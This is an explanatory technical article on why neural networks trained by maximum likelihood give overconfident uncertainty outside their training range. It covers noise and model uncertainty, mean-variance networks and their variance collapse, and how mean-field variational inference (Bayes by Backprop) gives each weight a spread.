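# Why neural networks trained by maximum likelihood are overconfident outside their training range, and when variational Bayesian networks are not

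## Two kinds of uncertainty and two ways to train a network

A neural network is a function with many adjustable constants, called weights, and training is the search for weights that make the function's outputs match a set of examples. Many networks come with an estimate of how far the true answer may lie from the prediction. This estimate is often reasonable for inputs like the training examples and often far too small for inputs unlike them, and the usual way of training, maximum likelihood, does nothing to enlarge it. Bayesian training, which keeps a distribution over weights instead of a single setting, often enlarges the estimate, but not always by the right amount.

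Suppose someone trains a ReLU network on inputs between −1 and 1, where the true rule is y = x² and the measurements scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each unit in a ReLU network outputs max(0, input), so the network's function consists of straight pieces that meet at kinks, and the last piece continues beyond the data. At x = 1 the true curve has height 1 and slope 2, so a network that fits the data well predicts about 1 + 2 × 9 = 19 at x = 10, where the right answer is 100. If the only uncertainty attached to this prediction is the scatter learned from the training data, the network's output is about 19 ± 0.1.

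ReLU networks typically extrapolate in straight lines. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained ReLU networks on curved functions, then fitted straight lines to the predictions outside the training range, along rays from the origin. The lines explained more than 99% of the variance in every case. They also proved that, for very wide two-layer networks, the slope along such a ray settles to a constant. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, point out that people often confuse two facts. The first is that a ReLU network has finitely many linear pieces, so the outermost ones must extend forever, however the network was trained. The second is the theorem of Xu and colleagues, which concerns the function found by gradient descent, the usual step-by-step training procedure.

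The line can also be correct. Xu and colleagues proved that a wide ReLU network recovers a linear rule everywhere, given enough training inputs covering all directions. In the small case, if the true rule were x² up to x = 1 and 2x − 1 beyond it, the prediction of 19 at x = 10 would be exactly right. That rule is identical to x² between −1 and 1, so it is impossible to distinguish the two by measuring only in that range.

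### A network as a probability model

To attach probabilities to any of this, read the network as a conditional distribution p(y | x, w): given an input x and weights w, it assigns a probability to every possible output y. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, start from this view, and it covers the two standard training losses. For regression the distribution is a Gaussian whose mean is the network's output f(x, w) and whose variance is σ². Its logarithm is

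log p(y | x, w) = −(y − f(x, w))² / 2σ² − ½ log(2πσ²).

With σ fixed, only the squared error depends on the weights, so making the observed outputs more probable is the same as reducing the squared error. For classification, the network outputs one probability per class, and the cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the observed class's probability. Training with either loss therefore fits a probability model.

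Maximum likelihood (ML) picks the single set of weights that makes the observed outputs most probable. It maximises the sum of log p(y | x, w) over the training examples, and this sum has no term for x = 10.

A prior p(w) is a distribution over weights, and so over functions, assumed before seeing data. Adding log p(w) to the sum and maximising again gives the MAP (maximum a posteriori) estimate, the single most probable set of weights given the data and the prior. If the prior is a Gaussian around zero with variance s², the added term is −w²/(2s²) for each weight, plus a constant. This term penalises large weights and is known as weight decay. Most networks trained with weight decay are therefore already MAP estimates. A MAP estimate is still a single function, so it extrapolates to 10 along a single straight line.

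The Bayesian alternative keeps every set of weights and attaches a probability to each. Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the distribution over weights after taking the data D into account:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D).

A prediction is then an average over the posterior,

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw,

so each setting of the weights contributes its own prediction in proportion to how plausible the data and the prior make it. This average is the predictive distribution. Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a network of useful size. In practice one draws some number of weight sets and averages their predictions, and methods differ in where the draws come from. Variational inference takes them from a simpler distribution, fitted to the posterior by maximising a quantity called the ELBO.

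### Splitting the predictive variance

A prediction can have two kinds of uncertainty. Noise uncertainty, or aleatoric uncertainty, is the scatter of outputs that would remain even if we knew the true function. In the small case, this is the 0.1. Model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, is uncertainty about which function is true.

The law of total variance separates them. For one fixed w, the output has mean f(x, w) and variance σ²(x, w), so the average of its square is σ² + f². Average that over the posterior, subtract the square of the overall mean, and what remains is

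Var(y | x, D) = (average over w of σ²(x, w)) + (variance over w of f(x, w)).

The average of σ² is the noise term. The variance of f is the model term, which measures how much the predicted mean varies across the plausible networks. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017) applied the identity to Bayesian networks, and this use has since become standard.

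Suppose the posterior in the small case consisted of three equally probable networks. All pass through height 1 at x = 1, but their last pieces have slopes of 1.78, 2.00 and 2.22. Near the edge of the data they are almost indistinguishable, but at x = 10 they predict 17, 19 and 21. The noise term of the variance is 0.1² = 0.01 and the model term is about 2.67, so the predictive standard deviation is about 1.64, compared with 0.1 from noise alone.

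The model term measures disagreement between draws of the weights. ML and MAP training produce a single set of weights, so the term is zero at every input. Kendall and Gal (2017) note in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* that the term vanishes when all draws coincide. If σ is also constant, the stated band is as wide at 10 as at 0. *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)* (2025) notes that in networks with random weights and constant noise, every change in predictive variance from one input to another comes from the model term.

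A network can output its own σ(x), so that the width of the band varies with x, but this changes only the noise term. Kendall and Gal say that a MAP network with a learned variance does not capture model uncertainty, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, conclude the same about the probabilistic output of ordinary networks. A network with a learned σ(x) could still produce a large σ at x = 10, but it would be extrapolating σ(x) just as it extrapolates the mean.

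The same identity holds for each class in a classifier. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) writes it in terms of p, the probability that one set of weights gives to a class. The noise term is the average of p(1 − p), and the model term is the variance of p. If two equally plausible networks give a class probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the averaged prediction is 0.5 and the total variance is 0.25, of which 0.24 comes from disagreement between the networks. If both networks give 0.5, the averaged prediction and total variance are the same, but all of the variance is noise. The averaged prediction alone is therefore not enough to distinguish noise from disagreement.

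Whether more data would reduce model uncertainty depends on where the data come from. Young (2026) shows this with a small example in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, which complicates the common definition, used by Kendall and Gal, of model uncertainty as whatever more data would remove. Inputs are either 0 or 1, and all the training data are at 0, where the labels are fair coin flips. The label at 1 equals a hidden bit that has no influence on anything at 0. However many examples one collects at 0, the uncertainty at 1 stays at one bit, all of it model uncertainty, but a single label at 1 removes it. Much the same holds for the network asked to predict at 10. Another million measurements between −1 and 1 would sharpen the curve there, but it would take a measurement at 10 to distinguish x² from the straight line.

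*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) raises a different objection, that quantities computed from a model are estimates made under that model's assumptions and can be badly off when data are finite. It also criticizes as misleading the common claim that model uncertainty increases for inputs away from the data and noise uncertainty does not. The paper is right that the identity does not imply this. The identity guarantees only that the model term is zero for a single set of weights and nonnegative for a distribution over many sets. Whether the term grows as the input approaches 10 depends on the network, the prior and how well the posterior is approximated.

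### Three meanings of "outside the training range"

The input 10 lies beyond the edge of the data, so prediction there is extrapolation. With several input variables, the edge is usually defined as that of the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every training input. This definition works well for a handful of variables but poorly for images. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, cite a theorem for points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions: a new point is likely to land inside the hull only if the data set has more than about 2^(d/2)/d points. For d = 100 that is roughly ten trillion. They also tested real images, using 30 randomly chosen features from a pretrained network, and found 14% of test images inside the hull for the handwritten digits of MNIST, 1% for ImageNet and none for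 CIFAR. Networks still classify such test images well, so the fact that an image lies outside the hull is little reason to distrust a prediction.

A gap is a region without data that has data on both sides. If a network is trained on inputs from −1 to −0.5 and from 0.5 to 1, predicting at 0 is interpolation by the hull definition, but the function is unobserved there, much as it is at 10. Foong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, named the uncertainty that belongs in a gap "in-between uncertainty". They say a well-calibrated network should be uncertain both far from the data and between separated clusters. A method can meet one of these requirements and fail the other.

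For images and text, "outside" usually means out-of-distribution (OOD), where the input comes from a different source than the training data, as when a classifier of handwritten digits receives a photograph of a shoe. No digit is the right answer, and the shoe's distance from the training data can't be measured along a single axis. In other cases the inputs look familiar but their relation to the output has changed, for example because a measuring instrument has drifted. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, count this as model uncertainty about where the learned rule is valid, and warn that whether the reported uncertainty rises at all depends on the method.

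### What counts as overconfident

A method is overconfident when its errors tend to be larger than its stated uncertainty implies. Haußmann and colleagues define this through coverage, calling a method overconfident if its 95% intervals contain the true outcome less than 95% of the time. A related check is to divide each error by the stated standard deviation. If the uncertainties are Gaussian and the right size, these ratios should have a standard deviation of about 1.

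In the small case the error at 10 is 81. The table gives that ratio for four possible bands around the prediction of 19, and a penalty that accounts for width, where lower is better. The penalty is error²/(2σ²) + log σ, which is the negative logarithm of the Gaussian density at the true value, without a constant.

| Stated standard deviation at x = 10 | Error in standard deviations | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
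| 0.1 (one network, noise only) | 810 | 328,048 |
| 1.64 (three networks, noise and disagreement) | 49.5 | 1,226 |
| 81 | 1 | 4.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.008 | 9.2 |

Disagreement among the three networks cuts the penalty by a factor of more than 260, but the prediction is still far too confident, because all three networks continue in a straight line and the truth does not. A band can therefore widen away from the data and still be badly calibrated. A band can also be too wide. The one in the last row easily contains the truth but is almost useless, and its penalty is higher than that of the band whose width matches the error. If the truth had followed the straight line, the narrowest band would have been the best of the four.

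A single test point provides little evidence, so tests average over many, and the result depends on which points are included. The coverage that Haußmann and colleagues describe is such an average, so it guarantees nothing at any particular input. A method that fails everywhere outside the training range can still show good coverage if most of the test set comes from inside it.

Researchers can check whether a band is too narrow by comparing it with outcomes at new inputs, but they can't tell from this whether the fault lies in the Bayesian model or in the approximation to its posterior. To find out, they compare methods that need little computation with two references.

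A Gaussian process (GP) is a distribution over functions, defined by how strongly the values at any two inputs correlate. In regression with Gaussian noise, its posterior mean and variance can be computed exactly with matrix algebra. Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020) proved in *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks* that the exact posterior of a Bayesian network converges to that of a GP as the network's layers widen.

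Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws sets of weights by simulating a particle that slides over the surface of the posterior, and with enough steps the draws come from the exact posterior. It is practical mainly for small networks. To run it on image and text models, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues spread the work over 512 specialised processors in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021). *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) found that separate runs from their image model differed by up to 8% in accuracy on some kinds of corrupted image, which suggests that HMC had not fully converged even with that much computation.

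## What maximum likelihood learns about noise, and why it stops at the edge of the data

In the small case, maximum likelihood estimated the stated noise of 0.1 from the training data. How it did so also explains why the band is no wider at x = 10.

### One noise level for all inputs

Take N training examples and write rᵢ for the residual yᵢ − f(xᵢ, w), the vertical distance between a measurement and the fitted curve. With the same σ at every input, the negative logarithm of the likelihood is, apart from a constant,

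L = (N/2) log σ² + (r₁² + … + r_N²) / 2σ².

To find the best σ, set the derivative of L with respect to σ² to zero:

N / 2σ² − (r₁² + … + r_N²) / 2σ⁴ = 0, so σ² = (r₁² + … + r_N²) / N.

The maximum likelihood estimate of the noise variance is the mean squared training residual. If the network has learned the curve y = x², the residuals are the measurement scatter, and σ is close to 0.1. This estimate doesn't depend on x, so the band is about ±0.1 at x = 0, 1 and 10.

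The estimate tends to be a little too small, because a fitted curve lies closer to its training points than the true curve does. For a model that is linear in its p adjustable constants, the ML variance is on average (N − p)/N times the true one. A parabola has three constants, so fitting one to 30 points gives an average estimate of 0.009 when the true variance is 0.01. The error is negligible when N is much larger than p, but modern networks often have more weights than training examples.

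### A second output for the variance

Noise often differs from one input to another. In 1994, Nix and Weigend, in *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression*, gave a network two outputs, a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), with an exponential function to keep the variance positive. Each training example contributes

½ log σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / 2σ²(x)

to the loss. The first term penalises a wide band and the second penalises a residual that is large for the band's width. The derivatives are

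with respect to μ(x): (μ(x) − y) / σ²(x),

with respect to σ²(x): (σ²(x) − (y − μ(x))²) / 2σ⁴(x).

The derivative of the loss with respect to the variance is zero when the variance equals the squared residual. If σ²(x) is too smooth to follow individual residuals, it settles near the local average of the squared residuals, which is a sensible estimate of the local noise variance. Nix and Weigend point out that training the variance output amounts to fitting a second network with the squared errors as its targets.

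This can work very well inside the training range. In their first test, the noise variance ranged from 0.02 to 1.02 and the network trained on 1,000 points. On 100,000 new points, 67.0% of errors were smaller than one predicted standard deviation and 94.6% were smaller than two. Perfectly calibrated Gaussian predictions would give 68.3% and 95.4%.

Their second test used the intensity of a laser, where the only noise was a small, known rounding error. Most of the variance the network learned came from places where it fitted the signal badly. A mean-variance network's noise estimate therefore includes any systematic error it makes at its training inputs. The band of two standard deviations was also somewhat too narrow on new data, covering 94.9% of the training errors but only 88.0% of the errors on later points.

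### What sets the variance where there are no data

To train the variance output, gradient descent needs the derivative of the total loss with respect to each weight. By the chain rule this is

Σᵢ (derivative of the loss with respect to σ²(xᵢ)) × (derivative of σ²(xᵢ) with respect to the weight),

with one term for each training input and, as before, none for x = 10. The variance at 10 does change during training, because the same weights also determine the variance at 0.5, but the change there is a side effect. Two networks that agree at every training input have exactly the same loss, even if one states a standard deviation of 0.001 at x = 10 and the other states 1,000.

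Architecture strongly influences which of these values comes out. In a ReLU network with an exponential variance output, log σ² is piecewise linear, so beyond its last kink it follows a straight line. Suppose the last kink is at x = 0.9 and σ is 0.1 at x = 1. If the slope of log σ² on that last piece is 1, σ reaches 9.0 at x = 10. If the slope is −1, σ shrinks to 0.0011. Between 0.9 and 1, where there are data, either slope changes σ by only 5%, which would be hard to notice without a great many measurements. Tanh hidden units, which Nix and Weigend used, level off far from the data, so the variance does too.

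The variance predicted outside the training range also depends on initialisation. A first-layer ReLU unit that outputs max(0, x − 3) is zero at every training input between −1 and 1, so its weights receive no gradient from the data. They keep their random starting values, apart from any weight decay, and the unit puts a bend in the variance at x = 3. The optimiser also affects the variance there, because different training procedures can end at different weights that fit the data equally well.

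*Reliable training and estimation of variance networks* (Detlefsen, Jørgensen and Hauberg, 2019) shows the result in a toy problem. The researchers drew inputs evenly between 0 and 10 and added noise to the curve x sin x, with a standard deviation that grew from 0.3 at the left edge to about 3 at the right. A mean-variance network trained by ML fitted the curve almost perfectly inside this range. Outside it, the predicted mean was poor, and the predicted variance did not increase to reflect that. The predicted variance was also significantly too small inside the range, which needs a separate explanation.

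A learned variance can rise for unfamiliar inputs. Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, trained networks to predict ten properties of molecules in the QM9 data set, then compared the variances for QM9 test molecules with those for molecules from another data set, Alchemy. This tests OOD inputs rather than a single variable beyond its range. With the standard loss, a random Alchemy molecule received a higher variance than a random QM9 molecule between 68% and 93% of the time, depending on the property, where 50% would mean no discrimination.

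So the side effect can be useful, but it isn't dependable. One modified training method scored about 40% on one property, which is worse than guessing, although results varied widely between runs. The networks also sum per-atom variances, so differences in molecular size could account for some of the ranking, although variance did not simply increase with atom count within QM9. Even when the ranking is correct, the predicted variance may be too small.

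### Two ways of fitting noise

"Fitting the noise" can mean two nearly opposite things. The network may estimate how far measurements scatter around the curve, or it may bend the curve through the individual noisy points, which leaves almost no scatter to estimate. Maximum likelihood training can do either, depending on how flexible the network is compared with the amount of data.

Maximum likelihood underestimates the noise variance more as the fitted mean becomes more flexible. If the mean can take a different value in each small neighbourhood, and each neighbourhood contains n points, the estimated variance is on average (n − 1)/n times the true noise variance. That average is 1% too small with 100 points per neighbourhood, half the true value with two, and zero with one.

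Detlefsen and colleagues attribute the narrow band partly to training on small random batches, as networks usually do. If a point has no neighbours in its batch, it provides information about the mean but not the variance, because one observation cannot determine both. There can therefore be enough data locally to fit a mean but too little to fit a variance.

The loss also favours the second kind of fit. For a single point with residual r, the best variance is r², and substituting this into the loss gives

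½ log r² + r² / 2r² = log|r| + ½.

This loss is −1.80 at r = 0.1 and −6.41 at r = 0.001, so a network flexible enough to pass within 0.001 of every training point can lower its training loss by 4.61 per point if it shrinks the variance to match. In the small case, the true function with the true noise level has an average loss of −1.80, so the interpolating network looks much better than the true function in training.

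The network is overconfident even at its training inputs, and it does far worse on new measurements there. If someone repeats a measurement at one of these inputs, the new value scatters around the true curve with variance 0.01. The old noise also displaces the fitted curve from the true one, which adds another 0.01 to the mean squared error. With a mean squared error of 0.02 and a stated σ of 0.001, the average loss is log 0.001 + 0.02/(2 × 0.001²), or about 9,993.

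### Collapse in large networks

A residual of zero makes the problem worse, because log|r| has no lower limit. Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, studied networks with enough weights to fit every training point. If μ and σ² can take any value at each input, both derivatives of the loss must be zero at a minimum. The derivative with respect to μ is zero only if the residual is zero, and the derivative with respect to σ² can then be zero only if the variance is zero, which no Gaussian density allows. Unregularised maximum likelihood therefore has no solution in this setting.

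A single training point is enough to cause this. If the fitted curve passes exactly through one measurement, the loss falls without limit as the variance there shrinks. Wong-Toi and colleagues note that even a heavily regularised mean can hit a point by chance, so the variance needs its own regularisation. With penalties on the weights, training produces a MAP estimate instead of a pure maximum likelihood estimate.

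They varied the weight of the penalties relative to the data and how that weight was divided between the mean and the variance. They trained networks with three hidden layers on simulated curves and four standard real datasets. When the mean was only lightly regularised, the fitted curve went through the training points and the predicted standard deviations were almost zero. With strong regularisation of the mean and little of the variance, the curve was nearly flat and the variance matched each residual, as if all the structure in the data were noise. Good fits lay in a region between these extremes, and small changes in the settings could abruptly change the network's behaviour.

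To check that this did not depend on the architecture, they replaced the networks with arbitrary smooth functions and penalised their slopes. The resulting equations predict much the same regions. The equations also imply simpler functions where data are sparse, but they hold only where the density of training inputs is positive, so they do not determine the variance at x = 10 in the small case.

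Jordahn and colleagues trace how the variance collapses during training. Once the residual at a point is zero, the derivative of the negative log-likelihood with respect to σ² is 1/(2σ²), which is positive, so each gradient step lowers the variance. The derivative is 50 at σ = 0.1 and 5,000 at σ = 0.01, so the collapse speeds up.

Their remedy is to estimate the variance from data not used to fit the mean. In the simplest version, they train the mean-variance network as usual, then multiply all its variances by the single constant that maximises the likelihood of held-out examples. They also tried training a network to predict only the mean. They then used held-out data to fit a simple linear model for each layer that predicts the variance from the layer's activity, and combined these models. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood on test data, where lower is better.

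| Quantity predicted | Variance trained with the mean | Same, rescaled on held-out data | Variance fitted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy of a molecule's highest occupied orbital | 281 | −1.94 | −1.96 |
| A molecule's internal energy | 27.8 | −2.86 | −3.45 |
| A molecule's zero-point vibrational energy | −4.49 | −4.81 | −4.97 |
| A person's age from a photograph | 27.4 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| House prices in California | 0.679 | 0.546 | 0.519 |
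| Release year of a song | 3.43 | 3.38 | 3.36 |

In the worst cases, rescaling the predicted variance by a single constant corrects nearly all of the error, so the networks had learned roughly which inputs needed more variance and had only the overall scale wrong. The collapse hardly affected the vibrational energies or the last two rows. Jordahn and colleagues suggest that the networks for house prices and songs stopped training before they could fit every training point exactly.

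Fitting the variance after the mean needs little data. For internal energy, fitting it to 200 held-out molecules was enough to beat the networks that learned mean and variance together. The idea is old. Nix and Weigend fitted their variance output to the half of the data they had not used for the mean, and warned that reusing the half they had used could lead to seriously underestimating the variance.

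Errors on held-out data include both the noise and the fitted mean's displacement from the true function. In the small case, fitting σ to these errors would give the interpolating network a σ of about 0.14, the square root of 0.02, which is the right width for its errors between −1 and 1. But the held-out examples come from the same range as the training examples, so they can correct a band that is too narrow there without adding any information about x = 10.

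### When a poor fit passes for noise

The learned band can also be too wide inside the data. *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022) describes a network trained on a sine curve of amplitude 0.4 with noise of only 0.01. After ten million updates, the network had still not learned part of the curve and predicted a large variance there instead. Training on squared error alone found the best fit in 100,000 updates.

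The cause is the division by σ²(x) in the derivative for the mean. Where the network has fitted a flat line through the sine, the typical residual is about 0.28, or 28 times the noise standard deviation. If the predicted variance grows to match, errors there count about 800 times less than equal errors where the fit is already good. Training then mostly improves the regions that already fit well. Down-weighting makes sense if the scatter is noise, but the loss also down-weights errors that come from a curve the network hasn't yet learned.

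Researchers have proposed several repairs:

- Seitzer and colleagues multiply each example's loss by a power of its current variance, treated as a constant when computing derivatives. This weakens the down-weighting, or removes it from the derivative for the mean altogether.
- Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2023), in *Optimal Training of Mean Variance Estimation Neural Networks*, hold the variance constant until the network has learned the mean, as Nix and Weigend had recommended. This solved the sine example. So did penalising the variance weights more strongly than the mean weights.
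- Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*, change the derivatives so that the mean trains exactly as it would in a network without a variance output.

Jordahn and colleagues did not have this problem when they trained until the mean had converged. They suspect that it appeared in earlier reports partly because researchers tend to stop training when the validation likelihood peaks, which may be before the mean has converged. Early stopping may explain some cases, but it hardly explains one in which a sine curve was still unlearned after ten million updates.

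All of these repairs change how much the residuals at training inputs count, or when they start to count. They make the band describe errors inside the data better, but the variance beyond the edge is still a by-product of fitting the training data.

### Specifying the width outside the data

One can keep a single set of weights and still make the band widen, by adding the missing information directly. Detlefsen and colleagues do this by building a value for distant inputs into the network. They place a number of reference points among the training inputs, compute the distance δ from a new input to the nearest one, and set

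σ²(x) = (1 − ν(δ)) × (learned variance) + ν(δ) × η.

Here η is a variance that the user chooses in advance, and ν(δ) = sigmoid(δ/γ − 6.9) is an S-shaped function that rises from almost 0 at a reference point to 1 far away. The parameter γ sets how quickly it rises. This is meant to imitate the Gaussian processes most often used in practice, whose variance returns to a fixed prior value far from the data.

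In the small case, suppose the user chooses η = 1 and there is a reference point at x = 1, a distance of 9 from x = 10. The stated standard deviation at x = 10 is then 0.94 with γ = 1 but only 0.17 with γ = 3. The network learns γ in training, but every training input lies close to a reference point, so the training set can hardly determine how fast the variance should rise in regions without data. It doesn't determine η either, and η would have to be about 6,600 to match the actual error of 81.

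A setting that widens the band at 10 can still leave it narrow in a gap between data points. If the data lie between −1 and −0.5 and between 0.5 and 1, the midpoint of the gap is only 0.5 from the nearest reference point. With γ = 1 and η = 1, the stated standard deviation at 0 is 0.11, barely above the noise. The method also assumes that Euclidean distance measures unfamiliarity well, but Detlefsen and colleagues caution that this assumption often fails with many input variables.

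They combined this rule with three changes to training that address the narrow band inside the data. On their toy problem, the combination was the only one of six methods whose predicted uncertainty followed the changing noise, did not underestimate it, and widened beyond the edge of the data. They designed the rule to produce that widening, so the toy problem mainly confirms that it works as intended. On four standard data sets, most of the improvement in likelihood came from two of the three training changes, drawing neighbouring points into the same batch and allowing for uncertainty about the variance itself.

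The other approach is to train on artificial inputs outside the data. *Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training* (Segonne, Zainchkovskyy and Hauberg, 2022) creates them by moving training inputs step by step towards regions where the estimated data density is lower. These artificial inputs have no measured outputs, so the loss there penalises any difference between the network's uncertainty and a distribution the user has chosen.

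The method uses variational inference for the noise precision, which is one divided by the variance, and not for the weights as a Bayesian network does. Each weight still has a single value. For each input, the network outputs a distribution over the precision, and the training objective pulls this distribution towards a prior. Because Segonne and colleagues train the mean first and apply the penalty only afterwards, the artificial inputs leave the mean unchanged. They criticise an earlier method, noise contrastive priors, for making the mean worse.

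In a simulated regression without artificial inputs, the variance settled at an arbitrary constant outside the data. Adding artificial inputs close to the edge of the data was enough to bring the variance to the chosen level farther out as well. This is convenient, since nobody could cover all of the space outside the data. But the variance beyond the outermost artificial input still depends on how the network extrapolates, because the loss contains no terms there either.

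The method needs a density estimate that correctly identifies where data are scarce, and Segonne and colleagues acknowledge that a poor one could put the artificial inputs in unhelpful places. It also needs a target width, which in the simulated regression they set to the largest noise level in the data. In the small case the noise is 0.1 everywhere, so the same choice would give a band of ±0.1 at x = 10, the same band as ordinary ML.

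With either method, the extra width goes into the noise term. A large σ(x) may then mean that measurements at x are very noisy or that nobody has taken any. Someone choosing where to measure next needs to know which, because one new measurement may teach very little where measurements are noisy and a lot where there are none. An ensemble of ML networks trained from different starting weights can distinguish these cases by how much the networks disagree, as a Bayesian network does by the disagreement between draws of its weights.

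## How variational training gives each weight a spread

Draws from a Bayesian network can disagree only if the weights vary from draw to draw. Mean-field variational inference, the most common form, gives each weight its own independent Gaussian with a mean μ and a standard deviation τ. Training finds both numbers for each weight, whereas maximum likelihood finds a single value.

### The training objective

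Write q(w) for the product of all these Gaussians. Training should bring q as close as possible to the posterior p(w | D), and the usual measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(q ‖ p(w | D)) = average over q of [log q(w) − log p(w | D)],

which is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It can't be computed directly, because the posterior contains p(D), an integral over all possible weights. But Bayes' rule says that log p(w | D) = log p(D | w) + log p(w) − log p(D), and substituting this gives

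KL(q ‖ p(w | D)) = log p(D) − [(average over q of log p(D | w)) − KL(q ‖ p(w))].

The expression in square brackets is the evidence lower bound (ELBO). It can never exceed the log evidence, log p(D), because the divergence on the left is never negative. Since log p(D) doesn't depend on q, raising the ELBO lowers the divergence from the posterior by the same amount.

Blundell and colleagues minimise the negative of the ELBO and call its two parts the likelihood cost and the complexity cost. If the prior is a Gaussian around zero with standard deviation s, the complexity cost of one weight is

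log(s/τ) + (μ² + τ² − s²) / 2s².

This is zero when μ = 0 and τ = s, so on its own it would return every weight to the prior. The part with μ² is the usual weight decay penalty. The part with τ is new, and it penalizes a narrow spread. With s = 1 and μ = 0, the total penalty for a weight is 1.8 at τ = 0.1 and 4.1 at τ = 0.01, and it grows without limit as τ approaches zero.

The likelihood cost moves μ towards values that fit the training data. It also usually shrinks τ, since random variation in a weight makes the fit worse. How far τ shrinks depends on how much worse the fit gets.

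The idea goes back to 1993, when Hinton and van Camp derived the same objective from data compression in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*. In their setup, a sender transmits a network's weights, followed by its errors on the training data, in as few bits as possible. A weight that hardly affects the errors can be sent imprecisely, which saves bits. They showed that the number of bits needed to send a noisy weight, minus the random bits used to pick its precise value, is exactly the weight's divergence from the prior. The random bits are subtracted because the receiver can recover them afterwards.

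They could calculate the objective exactly only for networks with one hidden layer and linear outputs. *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* (Graves, 2011) instead estimated it by drawing random weights, which works for almost any network. On a speech recognition task, the phoneme error rate was 23.8% with learned means and variances and 27.1% with maximum likelihood.

### Bayes by Backprop

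Gradient descent needs derivatives with respect to μ and τ, but the network runs on a random w. For the variances, Graves approximated the curvature of the loss by its squared gradient. Blundell and colleagues avoided the approximation by writing each random weight as a fixed function of μ, τ and separate noise. Their algorithm, Bayes by Backprop, stores an unrestricted number ρ and sets τ = log(1 + exp ρ), which is always positive. One round of training goes as follows:

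1. For every weight, draw ε from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Form w = μ + log(1 + exp ρ)·ε.
3. Run the network with these weights and compute f = log q(w) − log p(w) − log p(D | w), which estimates the negative ELBO from a single draw.
4. Use ordinary backpropagation to find g, the derivative of f with respect to w. The gradient for μ is g + ∂f/∂μ, and the gradient for ρ is g·ε/(1 + exp(−ρ)) + ∂f/∂ρ.
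5. Move μ and ρ a small step against their gradients, and start again with new noise.

Suppose a weight has μ = 0.5 and ρ = −2, so that τ is 0.127, and suppose a value of exactly 0.5 fits the data best. A draw of ε = 1.5 gives w = 0.690, which is too high, so the data's contribution to g is positive. A draw of ε = −0.8 gives w = 0.398, which is too low, so the contribution is negative. In both cases the contribution has the same sign as ε, so the data add a positive amount to g·ε, which pushes τ down. This push is stronger when the fit is more sensitive to the weight. The algorithm can therefore find how tightly the data constrain each weight without computing a second derivative.

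With large data sets, each round uses only a small batch of examples and a matching share of the complexity penalty, because the full penalty applies once to the whole data set. The method doubles the number of trained parameters. It doesn't need a formula for the divergence, so it can use priors other than a Gaussian. With a single Gaussian prior, Blundell and colleagues had test errors on MNIST digits between 1.82% and 2.04%, depending on the network's size, which is no better than the 1.83% to 1.88% of ordinary training. With a mixture of a wide and a narrow Gaussian, the errors were between 1.32% and 1.36%.

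A prediction is the average of the network's outputs over several weight sets drawn from q, and the variance among those outputs estimates the model term. Graves found that setting every weight to its mean and running the network once works well in practice. This may predict the output just as well, but a single run gives no estimate of the model term.

In regression, Blundell and colleagues kept the noise variance fixed. Monemi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *On weight and variance uncertainty in neural networks for regression tasks*, learn a distribution over it as well as over the weights, arguing that a fixed value can make predictions overconfident when data are limited. They use one noise level for all inputs, so learning it changes the noise term equally at x = 0 and x = 10.

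### What sets the final spread

Training settles where the gradients average to zero. Let c be the second derivative of −log p(D | w) with respect to one weight, averaged over q. It measures how sharply the fit gets worse as the weight moves. With a Gaussian prior, the average derivative of the cost with respect to τ is

cτ + τ/s² − 1/τ,

and setting it to zero gives

1/τ² = 1/s² + c.

The left side is the weight's final precision, which equals its precision under the prior plus whatever the data add.

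If a weight multiplies the input x, and 30 training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the squares of the inputs add up to about 10. With noise of 0.1, c is 10/0.1² = 1,000, and with s = 1, τ is 0.032. Four times as many measurements would halve τ.

With its incoming weights held fixed, the unit from the previous section outputs max(0, x − 3), which is zero at every training input. The data therefore don't constrain its output weight, so c = 0 and the weight stays at the prior, with μ = 0 and τ = 1. At x = 10 the unit outputs 7, so this weight contributes a standard deviation of 7 to the prediction there, but nothing between −1 and 1. Under maximum likelihood, the same weight would add no width to the band.

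The ELBO contains no more information about x = 10 than the likelihood does. It has one term for each training example and a divergence that involves only the weights, so nothing in training checks the width of the band at 10. If the band widens there, it does so because weights that the data don't tightly constrain have more influence there than at the training inputs. The amount of widening isn't learned either. With s = 0.01, the contribution of 7 would shrink to 0.07 without changing the fit to the training data.

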